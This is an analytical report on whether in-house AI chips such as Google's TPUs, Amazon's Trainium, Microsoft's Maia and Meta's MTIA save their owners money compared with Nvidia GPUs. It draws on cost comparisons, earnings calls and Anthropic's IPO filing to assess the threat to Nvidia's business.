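In 2016, before AI chips became a large business, Ikuo Magaki and colleagues studied data centres full of custom chips, such as those that mine Bitcoin, and proposed the "two-for-two rule". According to AcaWiki's *ASIC Clouds*, which summarises their paper, a custom chip will probably save money if a year of running the work on existing hardware costs more than twice the one-off cost of designing the chip, and the chip at least halves the cost of each operation.

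If a company spends $20 million a year running a task on existing hardware, a chip that costs $10 million to design and halves that spending recovers its design cost in a year. Khazraee and colleagues give the example of YouTube spending $30 million a year on converting video. A $10 million chip that at least halved that bill would save at least $15 million a year and recover its design cost within eight months.

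A company can also break even with a smaller improvement if it has more work. If the new chip divides the cost of the work by *k*, the company breaks even once the cost of the work on the old chips reaches *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) times the design cost. This threshold is twice the design cost when *k* is 2, three times when *k* is 1.5 and six times when *k* is 1.2. In the example above, the in-house chip cuts the cost of equivalent work from $60,000 to $50,000, so *k* is 1.2. The 100,000 Nvidia chips needed to break even would cost $6 billion over their lives, six times the design cost. A hyperscaler that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on accelerators can profit from a chip that falls well short of the two-for-two rule.

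Khazraee and colleagues refined the rule by asking which manufacturing process a designer should choose. At 28 nanometres, computing on their neural-network chip cost about 1/400 as much as on an Nvidia GPU of the time. Moving to 16 nanometres cut that cost by a further 60% but doubled the design cost. Because the older process had already saved so much, the extra $4.3 million paid off only for work that would have cost nearly $3 billion on GPUs. They concluded that many custom chips should use older, cheaper processes.

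The method still holds, but the advice to use an old manufacturing process does not suit today's AI chips. The GPU in the comparison, the Tesla K20X, dated from 2012 and had no dedicated AI circuits. Nvidia's current GPUs have them and use advanced manufacturing. A chip that starts with an advantage of two to one or less could lose all of it by using an old process.

### Delays, failed designs and idle chips

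These calculations hold only if the chip arrives on time, works and stays busy. A late chip faces a better competitor. Suppose the in-house chip in the illustrative case arrives a year late, and Nvidia by then sells a chip that is 25% faster, the yearly gain Huang credits to manufacturing alone, for the same $40,000. The in-house chip's relative performance drops from 0.8 to 0.64, and the buyer loses $2,500 on each Nvidia chip it replaces. In practice Nvidia charges more for faster chips, which reduces the loss from arriving late. Patel and colleagues note that the TPU v6 came close to the H100's rated speed but arrived two years later. The TPU v7 followed Nvidia's Blackwell by about one year, with a much smaller performance gap than earlier TPUs had.

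Failed designs raise the cost of the successful ones. If a company cancels every second design, it spends $2 billion for each one it uses, and the break-even volume at 0.8 doubles to 200,000 chips. It also has to find other chips for the work it had planned to move, possibly at short notice and during a shortage.

At a relative performance of 0.8, in-house chips save nothing if one in six sits idle while the Nvidia chips stay busy. A cloud company can usually rent out spare Nvidia GPUs, but fewer customers want a chip that only the company's own engineers know how to program. Selling TPUs to outsiders therefore reduces Google's risk as well as spreading its design costs. Breakdowns also leave chips idle, and according to Patel and colleagues, Google deliberately gives up some peak speed in its TPUs to keep more of them running.

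### How TPUs compare with Nvidia's systems

Hyperscalers' own claims about savings are hard to check, but SemiAnalysis has published two detailed comparisons. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that a TPU v7 would cost Google 44% less to own than a GB200, one of the Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia sells in large racks. An outside customer renting the TPU might pay up to 30% less than for a GB200, and 41% less than for the newer GB300. The TPU is rated about 10% slower than the GB200, so the same amount of computing would cost Google about 38% less than on a GB200, and the outside customer up to about 22% less.

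That comparison used rated speeds, which no chip reaches in practice. GPUs typically achieve about 30% of theirs in training. Patel and colleagues expected TPUs to come closer to their own rated speeds, because Nvidia and AMD advertise speeds that their chips cannot sustain without exceeding their power limits. They also thought only customers with strong engineering teams would get the full benefit, such as Anthropic, which had hired compiler experts from Google.

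Ten months later, *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) reported the first results for the TPU v7 in SemiAnalysis's inference benchmark. The benchmark ran Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model with 397 billion parameters, on TPUs and on Nvidia's B200 and B300. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens (pieces of text) and 1,000 output tokens. All the chips used 8-bit numbers, and the same chips processed the input and generated the output.

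When each user received 100 tokens per second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the TPU, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. The TPU did best with 256 requests running at once, when each user got about 20 tokens per second. At that load, it delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. But users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300.

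These figures use the price an outside buyer pays for TPUs. Ibarra and colleagues put Google's own cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, which raises the TPU's advantage at the same point to 77% over the B200 and 130% over the B300. The other hourly costs below are derived from their published ratios.

| Chip and owner | Cost per chip-hour | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v7, Google | $1.03 | $36,000 |
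| TPU v7, outside buyer | $1.21 | $42,000 |
| B200 | $1.73 | $61,000 |
| B300 | $2.26 | $79,000 |

The totals for Google's TPU and the B200 are close to the $40,000 and $60,000 in the illustrative case, and their relative performance is also close to that case. The published costs imply that, at 100 tokens per second, a TPU handled about 86% as many tokens as a B200. Google would then save nearly $19,000 over four years for each B200 it replaced, so a $1 billion design would pay for itself after about 54,000 replacements. Epoch AI estimates that Google received 51,000 TPU v7s in the third quarter of 2025 alone, early in the chip's production.

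The result depends heavily on the settings. Nvidia's chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but makes the answers somewhat worse. The TPU v7 can't do this in hardware, so Nvidia keeps the lead when buyers accept the lower precision. Nvidia also does better when a large system uses some chips to read the input and others to write the answer. In that setup, a rack of GB300s gave about 30% more performance per dollar than TPUs at medium response times, even with the TPUs priced at Google's internal cost. The TPUs were not yet splitting the work this way, because Google had not finished the version of the software it offers to outsiders. Ibarra and colleagues expected Google to close the gap within months.

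The test warrants caution. Google's engineers spent hundreds of hours preparing the software for this one model, and outsiders could not yet download it. The test also compared TPUs with Blackwell, and Nvidia has since begun shipping Vera Rubin. Ibarra and colleagues expect the TPU 8i, which does support 4-bit numbers, to compete with Vera Rubin, but had not yet tested it.

Relative performance can also change long after a buyer has installed its chips. In another test, SemiAnalysis raised the output of a single B300 from about 1,000 tokens per second to 14,000 through software changes alone. A buyer that compares a well-tuned chip with a poorly tuned one could easily make the wrong choice. On current evidence, Google's TPUs are cheaper than Blackwell for much inference work, usually by less than the headline 50% to 96%, and Nvidia is still cheaper for some of it. This result provides little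 evidence about weaker in-house chips, since few companies have built one that reaches 86% of a B200's performance.

### Using an alternative to bargain

An in-house chip can save a buyer money even if the buyer uses few of them, because Nvidia may cut its price to keep the order. The most the buyer should pay for an Nvidia chip is the cost of the equivalent in-house chips minus the Nvidia chip's site cost. In the illustrative case, with relative performance at 0.8, that limit is $30,000. If Nvidia cut its price from $40,000 to $30,000, a buyer of a million GPUs would save $10 billion, ten times the cost of designing the chip. But if relative performance were 0.6, the in-house chip would be worth using only if Nvidia charged more than about $46,700, so the buyer could not credibly threaten to switch at $40,000.

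In November 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that OpenAI, the best-known example, had saved about 30% on all its Nvidia computing before installing any TPUs. They argued that Nvidia prefers investing in important customers to cutting prices, because a price cut would reduce its gross margin and frighten investors. The Decoder also reported the 30% figure but took it from SemiAnalysis, so both accounts rely on one estimate.

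An investment from Nvidia differs from a discount because the customer gives up shares in return. If Nvidia invests $30 in a customer for every $100 of chips it buys, the customer spends only $70 of its existing cash but also gives Nvidia $30 worth of shares. The customer benefits only if raising that money elsewhere would have cost more. For a young company that needs tens of billions of dollars, the benefit could be large, though probably less than 30% of the chips' price. Google and Microsoft can easily pay for chips themselves, so they would gain little from such a deal.

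It is also hard to show that TPUs were the reason Nvidia invested in OpenAI. Nvidia might have done so anyway to make sure that a fast-growing customer could afford its chips. But Huang's regret that he let Google and Amazon finance Anthropic gives SemiAnalysis's account some support.

Nvidia has bargaining power too. Patel and colleagues say that neoclouds in which Nvidia owns shares, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, have a strong incentive to keep TPUs out of their data centres. They expected more neoclouds to have to choose between hosting TPUs and securing a good supply of Nvidia's newest systems.

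### Why Nvidia expects a lower margin

Nvidia reported that its gross margin rose from 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025 to 74.8% a year later, which suggests that it hadn't given its customers large price cuts. It now expects the margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January 2027, according to the press release on TechPowerUp.

Either lower prices or higher costs could produce that drop. At a 75% margin, a product that sells for $100 costs $25 to make. The margin falls to 71.5% if Nvidia cuts the price to about $88 or if the cost rises to $28.50.

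Nvidia attributes the drop in its gross margin to costs. On its August earnings call, it said that memory prices had risen faster than it expected (TMTPost, *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%*). It predicted that the margin would bottom out in the quarter to January, then recover to 72% to 73% in the following fiscal year as its own price increases took effect and it released newer, more profitable products. Huang said that Nvidia had absorbed earlier cost increases and had now decided to "rip the band-aid off" (Moriarty, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*). In November, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also linked a new pricing strategy for the coming fiscal year to rising costs. Blackwood points to another possible cause. Nvidia now sells complete racks more often, and their parts have different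 costs.

Rising costs explain Nvidia's falling margin better than competition does. Nvidia plans to raise prices and forecasts sales growth of about 75%, which would be unlikely if it were losing orders to cheaper rivals. Its margin can also fall without it earning any less on each chip. If the cost of a $100 product rises from $25 to $28.45 and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount, it still makes $75, but its margin drops from 75% to 72.5%, the middle of its forecast for next year. Gross profit should keep rising, from about $87 billion in the quarter ending in October to about $93 billion in the next, which is a week longer.

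Competition may still limit how much of the cost Nvidia passes on. In-house chips also need high-bandwidth memory, so their owners pay more too. If more expensive memory adds $3,000 to the cost of each chip in the illustrative case and Nvidia raises its price by the full amount, the saving from an in-house chip at 0.8 falls from $10,000 to $9,250. If Nvidia absorbs the increase, the saving falls to $6,250. Nvidia would therefore make in-house chips less attractive by holding its prices down during a memory shortage, without announcing a price cut.

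Gross margin also misses some of the ways Nvidia competes. When Nvidia buys shares in a customer or guarantees a customer's debts, it does not count the money as a cost of making chips, so it could spend heavily to keep OpenAI or Anthropic from moving to other chips and still report a gross margin above 70%.

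## Google and Amazon: in-house chips used at large scale

Google and Amazon are the only hyperscalers that have installed in-house chips in very large numbers, so their records are the best evidence of how quickly and how far a big buyer moves away from Nvidia.

Google began making its own chips because of expected demand from voice search. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the company had discussed GPUs and custom chips for its data centres since 2006, but held back because the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare capacity it already owned. In 2013, a projection showed that if people searched by voice for three minutes a day, using the neural networks that had recently improved speech recognition, Google would need to double its data centres. Meeting that demand with ordinary processors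 would have been very expensive.

Google set out to build a chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. Its engineers designed, built and deployed the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in its data centres within 15 months, and Google has used TPUs since 2015. The first TPU could only run models that had already been trained, so Google kept buying GPUs for training.

### How a TPU differs from a GPU

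The first TPU has a grid of 256 by 256 small calculators at its centre. Each one holds a single number from the AI model. Data enters at the left edge and moves one step to the right with each clock tick. Every calculator multiplies the number passing through by the number it holds, adds the result to a running total, and passes the total on. The chip therefore reads a number from memory once and uses it 256 times. This saves a lot of energy because reading from a large memory takes much more power than arithmetic.

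A GPU gets its speed by running thousands of small tasks side by side. When one task has to wait for data, the GPU switches to another. That works for many kinds of program, but the chip needs extra circuits to manage the switching, and the time each request takes varies. On the TPU, software fixes the order of the work in advance. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip, and each request takes almost the same amount of time.

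The developers of one Google application required 99% of answers within seven milliseconds. To meet that limit, Nvidia's K80 GPU could run at only 37% of its maximum output, while Google's TPU could run at 80% because its timing was more predictable.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the chips on six applications that represented 95% of Google's neural-network inference. One TPU was on average about 15 times as fast as one K80 chip, weighted by how much Google used each application. A TPU server did 14 to 16 times as much work per watt as a K80 server. Google would not publish what it paid for chips, so the comparison uses power as a stand-in for cost.

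These are Google's own measurements, and the K80 was easy to beat because it lacked the TPU's fast 8-bit arithmetic. But the TPU was designed in a rush and had slow memory. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed. The TPU also had few power-saving features, and at a tenth of its full load it still drew 88% of its full power.

No TPU has a lead close to that large today. Nvidia has since added matrix circuits to its GPUs, and Google now saves money mainly by paying less for each chip, rather than by using faster chips.

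### Ten years from the first TPU to most of Google's computing

Google announced its second TPU in 2017. It could train models as well as run them, and Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers the following year. Later generations were faster, and Google linked them in larger groups. Google offered the v5p and v6e while the H100 was Nvidia's main product, and the v7 followed in 2025. In April 2026 Google split the eighth generation into two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference.

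By the end of 2025, TPUs supplied around three quarters of Google's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. That was ten years after Google installed the first TPU and twelve years after it started the project. TPUs may have supplied more than half well before then, but the date can't be determined from Epoch AI's figures for Google's chips, which start in late 2022.

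Google kept buying Nvidia chips during those ten years. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022. If a quarter of that comes from other companies' chips, those chips make up about 6% of the world's total. A company can meet most of its computing needs with its own chips and remain one of Nvidia's largest customers, because those needs also grow.

Google also had an unusually easy start. The six applications in the 2017 comparison were between 100 and 1,500 lines of code each, mostly written with TensorFlow, Google's own software for building AI models. Because Google owned the applications, the software and the data centres, it could move the work to a new chip without persuading anyone outside the company. It also knew before designing the chip that there would be work for it.

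### Amazon's slower start

Amazon's first accelerator, Inferentia, became available in 2019 and was for inference only. Trainium, its training chip, followed in 2022. Amazon offered both mainly for rent to cloud customers, but using them meant adapting software to a chip that no other cloud offered, and most customers stayed with Nvidia. In December 2024, five years after Inferentia's launch, SemiAnalysis was still only predicting that Amazon would have competitive chips. Epoch AI lists every hyperscaler except Google as relying mostly on Nvidia, so six years after Inferentia's launch, Amazon's own chips still provided less than half of its AI computing capacity.

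Trainium gained a large, skilled user in Anthropic, as the TPU had in Google's own teams. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and calls Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner". Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main investors, so it has in effect paid for part of the demand for its own chip. Contracts published with Anthropic's IPO filing cap Amazon's stake at 12% and tie some of Amazon's funding to computing-capacity milestones, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

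Amazon still does not publish Trainium's revenue. Amazon (2026) reported sales of $46.0 billion for its cloud division, AWS, in the quarter to September 2026, up 39%, but that figure covers everything the division sells. On the earnings call, management said that customers' spending commitments for Trainium and Graviton, which is an ordinary processor rather than an accelerator, had grown more than 20-fold in a year (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Amazon also said that customers using the two chips had saved more than $2 billion in the quarter, but did not say what it was comparing the chips with.

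Much of the 20-fold rise could come from one contract rather than many new customers. Anthropic signed a very large agreement with Amazon in April 2026, within the year the figure covers.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said on the call that AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (*Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) covers the call in detail). That would be about 2.25 million a year, or nearly 570,000 a quarter. But Jassy did not say how many were Trainium and how many were Nvidia's. A count of chips would also overstate Trainium's share of computing power, since a Trainium2 has much less of it than a current Nvidia GPU.

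Jassy argues that owning the chip gives AWS "some structural cost advantages". He is probably right, given how little Amazon seems to pay for Trainium's rated computing power, but Amazon's results can't confirm it because they don't separate profits on Trainium from profits on rented GPUs. Amazon's spending gives it a strong reason to want cheaper chips. It expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, which also includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its free cash flow over the year to September was minus $42.4 billion.

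### Google begins selling TPUs

Until 2026, customers generally had to rent TPUs through Google's cloud. In April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would consider selling them to AI laboratories, financial firms and users of scientific computing. Google made its first deliveries to customers' own data centres in the second quarter, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). It recorded little revenue from these sales at first and expected more in 2027.

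Sales picked up sooner than that forecast suggested. In the third quarter, sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google's cloud division. Thomas Kurian, the division's chief executive, discussed that growth on Alphabet's October earnings call. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Kurian counted more than 100 significant TPU customers. Most of them presumably still rent the chips. Google sells whole systems, including the networking and software, much as Nvidia does.

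Google did not say how much these sales brought in. The cloud division's quarterly revenue rose by $15.5 billion from a year earlier, to $30.7 billion, and Kurian said that growth was very strong even without the TPU systems. If the systems made up as much as a third of the increase, they brought in about $5 billion, less than 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the closest fiscal quarter.

Google is also finding other companies to sell its TPUs through. Oracle announced in October 2026 that its cloud would offer the TPU 8t and 8i from 2027. Parekh writes that Oracle will be the first major cloud outside Google to do so and is reportedly buying the chips itself. Google has a similar agreement with Crux AI, an infrastructure company. OpenAI reportedly plans to buy TPUs as well. Amazon intends to follow Google by offering Trainium outside AWS in late 2027.

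Oracle is the most significant of these customers for Nvidia. It has no accelerator programme like Google's, and Epoch AI attributed 7% to 8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to it in 2025. Oracle has not said how many TPUs it will buy or whether they will replace any Nvidia orders.

### How Google and Broadcom help buyers pay

Few of the companies that want TPUs can pay for both the chips and the buildings to house them. A lender that finances a new data centre needs to know that the tenant will pay rent for many years, and a young AI company may not seem safe enough. Google helps by promising to pay the rent if the tenant defaults, so the lender can treat the rent as nearly certain and the tenant can fill the building with TPUs.

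*Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Google had agreed to cover up to $44 billion of such payments, up from $6.5 billion nine months earlier. Google pays only if a tenant fails, so the $44 billion is a limit on its losses, not an amount it has spent. Nvidia's guarantees, which SemiAnalysis put at $530 billion in the same month, are about twelve times as large. The two totals cover different kinds of promise, but Google has adopted one of Nvidia's methods of winning customers.

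Broadcom goes further with an agreement, in effect since March 2026, to accept up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter instead of paying. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Under the agreement's terms, as quoted by Rijo, Broadcom will "in no event" pay out the money in cash, so Anthropic can use it only for the chips.

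Outside investors are putting up money too. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by Apollo and Blackstone, in which a new company would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would support the chips' resale value for the investors who are repaid first. Augment had seen no confirmation that the deal had closed.

These arrangements lend some support to Huang's claim that Anthropic chose its suppliers partly for their money. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A buyer that can pay its rent with notes will accept a chip that is somewhat harder to use. But Anthropic would have little reason to borrow at 9% for chips that did not meet its needs, and it had trained leading models on TPUs before Broadcom's notes existed.

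The financing also makes TPU sales more vulnerable than they appear. If AI revenue disappoints, Google may have to pay other companies' rent at the same time as customers want fewer TPUs, and Broadcom could be left with unpaid notes and used chips that have lost value. Nvidia faces the same risk on a larger scale.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic is the largest known outside user of both companies' chips, and its commitments show how much of the demand for those chips is firm. It published the first full figures for these commitments in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before a planned sale of shares, and amended them a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an amended total of $895.4 billion for computing, compared with third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion.

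Other totals in the press are very different. Parekh reported close to $800 billion, based on the first version of the filing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $417 billion of contracts to an estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for later years. Earlier announcements were vaguer still. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom. Gigawatts measure a data centre's power supply, and an agreement for "up to" a given amount does not commit anyone to all of it.

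The minimum payments are the firmest figures. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports them from the amended filing. Parekh's figure for the Broadcom leases comes from the first version of the filing.

| Anthropic's commitment | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3bn | Anthropic pays any shortfall if it uses less |
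| Amazon, May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110.0bn | Anthropic pays any shortfall if it uses less |
| TPU systems through Broadcom | $161.2bn | Five-year leases |
| More TPU computing, 2028 to 2031 | $125bn to $150bn | An estimate, not listed among its obligations |
| All computing and infrastructure | $895.4bn | Contracts with many suppliers |

Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon come to $231.3 billion, about a quarter of the total. It owes the money only as they deliver the capacity. Spread evenly, the contracts are worth about $16.5 billion a year to Google and $11.0 billion to Amazon. That is roughly 13% of the Google cloud division's current annual revenue and 6% of AWS's, which is a lot for one customer but not enough to sustain either business on its own.

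Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cited reports of an Amazon Trainium deal worth nearly $100 billion. The binding minimum for what is probably the same deal is $110 billion. Neither the Amazon minimum nor the Google one is purely a chip order. Parekh notes that the first filing did not specify how much of the Google contract was for TPUs, and the Amazon minimum may also cover storage, ordinary processors and rented GPUs.

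Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, while it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of the year. Other companies own the hardware and rely on Anthropic's rent to pay their lenders. Anthropic can probably afford the next year's payments, since it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within twelve months. After that, it depends on its revenue continuing to grow quickly, especially because most of its computing goes to research (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

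Anthropic, the developer with the most experience of TPUs and Trainium, also still buys Nvidia capacity. Forlini reports that between May and October 2026 Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029, all on Nvidia GPUs. Its contract with Microsoft, which relies mainly on Nvidia, has a minimum of $44.9 billion. The SpaceX maximum can't be compared directly with the Google minimum, but Anthropic is adding Nvidia capacity on a similar scale. It has spent years building software that sends each job to whichever chip suits the job, which it says reduces its dependence on any one supplier.

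### Why selling chips threatens Nvidia more than using them

When only Google used TPUs, the most Nvidia could lose to them was Google's own orders, worth about $17 billion a year, or 9% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue on Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. By selling TPUs to other companies, Google can also compete for the other 91%, including orders from companies that could never afford to design an accelerator.

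Selling TPUs to outside customers spreads Google's design costs over more chips. It also gives Google a reason to improve the software for those customers, which it neglected when nearly all TPU users were its own engineers. Smaller buyers gain an alternative to mention when they negotiate with Nvidia, which until now only the hyperscalers and a few AI developers have had.

During a shortage, however, Google's sale of a TPU may not reduce Nvidia's sales. Suppose one TPU can replace one GPU, and Google needs 120 accelerators but can get only 100 TPUs, so it buys 20 GPUs. If Google then sells 10 of its TPUs to Oracle, Oracle needs 10 fewer GPUs but Google needs 10 more, and Nvidia's sales stay the same. Nvidia loses sales only if the outside orders lead Google to have more TPUs made.

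The result is very different if a slump cuts Google's needs to 90. Google then stops buying GPUs and has 10 spare TPUs. If those 10 sit idle, Nvidia loses 20 orders. If Google sells them to companies that would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, Nvidia loses 30. Google would also have a strong reason to sell them cheaply, since it had already paid for them. TPU sales therefore add to the danger described in the scarcity view.

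Google seems close to a shortage of TPUs for now. Pichai said in July that its first priority was "making sure we are allocating what we need" to compete in developing AI, and that outside sales would depend on how much supply was left. Google keeps most of its TPUs for its own use or for its cloud.

That priority also puts off some buyers. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with it, may put their own needs first when computing is scarce, and could learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Nvidia is a safer supplier in that respect because it makes most of its money from selling hardware, not from a rival chatbot. A company that competes with Google may pay more for a GPU for that reason alone.

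### Why Google and Amazon still buy from Nvidia

The usual explanation is that Nvidia's chips are for cloud customers and the in-house chips are for the company's own work. Huang has said that most Nvidia chips at Amazon are for cloud customers. Neither Amazon nor Google publishes the split, and Huang had an interest in describing those orders as ones in-house chips could not replace.

The explanation is at best incomplete for Google. On the July call, Pichai said, "We are using both TPUs and GPUs mainly for serving our models." Some of those models serve paying cloud customers, so the remark does not show how many GPUs Google rents out directly. But customers who use Gemini through Google's cloud do not choose the chip that runs it, so Google could move that work to TPUs if it had enough of them.

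How much revenue Nvidia could lose depends on how many of Google's GPUs serve customers who insist on Nvidia. If half do, Google could replace only the other half, which would have been worth about $8 billion to $9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in 2025. If almost none do, nearly all of the $17 billion depends on how quickly Google can get more TPUs.

Amazon probably has less freedom than Google to rely on its own chips. Its Bedrock service lets customers use models from many developers, and in the third quarter it added models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Jassy expects six to eight leading models to be in wide use within two to three years, with most customers using several. A developer that has tuned its model for GPUs may see no reason to tune it again for Trainium, so Amazon is likely to need more kinds of chip as it offers more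 models. Anthropic has tuned its models for Trainium, but no other customer is known to have done so on the same scale.

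## Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI: newer chip programmes

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft and Meta together accounted for about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. OpenAI rents most of its computing, and cloud companies place many of their orders to meet its demand. All three have designed their own accelerators, but none yet relies mainly on them. Nvidia therefore has more to lose from these companies than from Google, which already does most of its AI work on TPUs.

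### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft announced its first in-house accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023 and has described it as built for AI work in its Azure cloud. The next version was due to enter mass production in 2025, but The Information reported in June 2025 that design changes and staff departures had delayed it by at least six months, and that it would fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell. Microsoft released it as Maia 200 in January 2026.

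According to Microsoft's launch announcement, *Maia 200*, AI models ran on the chip within days of the first packaged part arriving, and the first rack reached a data centre in less than half the time that comparable programmes take. Both measures start with the first finished chip, so they leave out any time lost in design.

Microsoft also claimed that Maia 200 gave 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it then had, which would cut the cost of a given amount of work by about 23%. At that saving, even a $5 billion design would pay for itself once it took over work that would have cost about $22 billion on the existing hardware. Microsoft expects capital spending of more than $175 billion in 2026, so it could reach that volume. But the comparison was with chips Microsoft already owned, and the company started up its first Vera Rubin system from Nvidia less than two months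 later, according to Converge Digest.

Maia 200 runs Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, at sites in the United States, Europe and Australia. It handles OpenAI's models, Microsoft's own MAI models and open models. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and Foundry, a service for businesses that build on AI models, were to follow by the end of 2026, according to *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (Peddie, 2026). Microsoft can move these products to Maia without asking its customers because they see the same model whichever chip runs it. Nvidia GPUs still did most of Microsoft's inference in October 2026, according to *微软准备在数据中心大规模部署自研芯片 规模达数吉瓦* (Sina Finance, 2026).

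#### The plan for 2027

Microsoft announced Maia 300 on 12 October 2026 and said it might install more than a million in 2027, according to Reuters' *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026). Two months earlier, *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Microsoft was trying to reserve capacity at TSMC for more than 300,000. The million-chip figure is an ambition that Microsoft qualified with "potentially".

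Microsoft speaks of "multi-gigawatt deployments" starting in 2027. A rack of 96 Maia 300s draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Before counting the building's own cooling, a million chips would therefore need about 1.7 gigawatts, just short of two, and 300,000 would need only about half a gigawatt.

Microsoft designed Maia 300 to ease a memory bottleneck. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, so its arithmetic units are often idle. Maia 300 therefore has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth of Maia 200 but at most 36% more calculating speed. Microsoft says a full Maia 300 rack produces up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. Since the new rack holds twice as many chips, Peddie puts the gain per chip at about 3.5 times and attributes much of it to memory.

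Microsoft's efficiency claims are hard to reconcile. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that Maia 200 delivers up to 1.7 times the output per watt of leading GPU systems on certain Teams and Copilot features. Maia 300 supposedly delivers more than 2.5 times the output per watt of Maia 200. Together, these figures would give Maia 300 more than four times the output per watt of GPU systems, yet Microsoft claims a lead of only 40%. Either the GPU systems in the Maia 300 comparison are about three times as efficient as those in the Maia 200 comparison, or the tests measured different work. Microsoft did not name the systems behind the 40% figure, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have questioned it.

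#### How much of Nvidia's business is at stake

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in October 2025 that the company's long-term aim was to use mainly its own chips in its data centres. A year later, Microsoft announced a narrower plan to make Maia the main system for inference in its own products, which leaves out training and the GPUs that Azure customers rent. Microsoft has not said what share of its AI work Maia will do or named any outside customers. If Huang is right that most of Microsoft's Nvidia chips serve cloud customers, Maia could take over all the inference in Microsoft's own products and still replace less than half of those chips.

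A rough upper limit on Nvidia's lost sales comes from assuming that Microsoft has a fixed amount of power and would otherwise have used it for Nvidia chips. A GB300 rack draws 142 kilowatts for 72 GPUs, so the power for a million Maia 300s would run about 880,000 GPUs. At Epoch AI's price of $43,000 each, Nvidia would lose $38 billion in sales, or about 16% of what hyperscalers now pay it in a year. With 300,000 Maia chips, it would lose about $11 billion, or 5%. In a shortage the actual loss would be smaller, because Microsoft would probably use many of the Maia chips in addition to the GPUs it could get.

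Microsoft does not appear to have stopped buying Nvidia chips. In April 2026 it expanded a deal with the neocloud Nscale to cover more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin GPUs in Norway, according to Converge Digest.

### Meta's MTIA

Meta's first attempt at an in-house AI chip failed. It had planned to install an inference chip widely in 2022, but Reuters reported in 2023 that Meta had dropped the plan after a small trial and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. In May 2023 Meta announced the first Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), which it had designed in 2020. Meta said the chip ran simpler ranking models more efficiently than GPUs did, but not the most complex ones.

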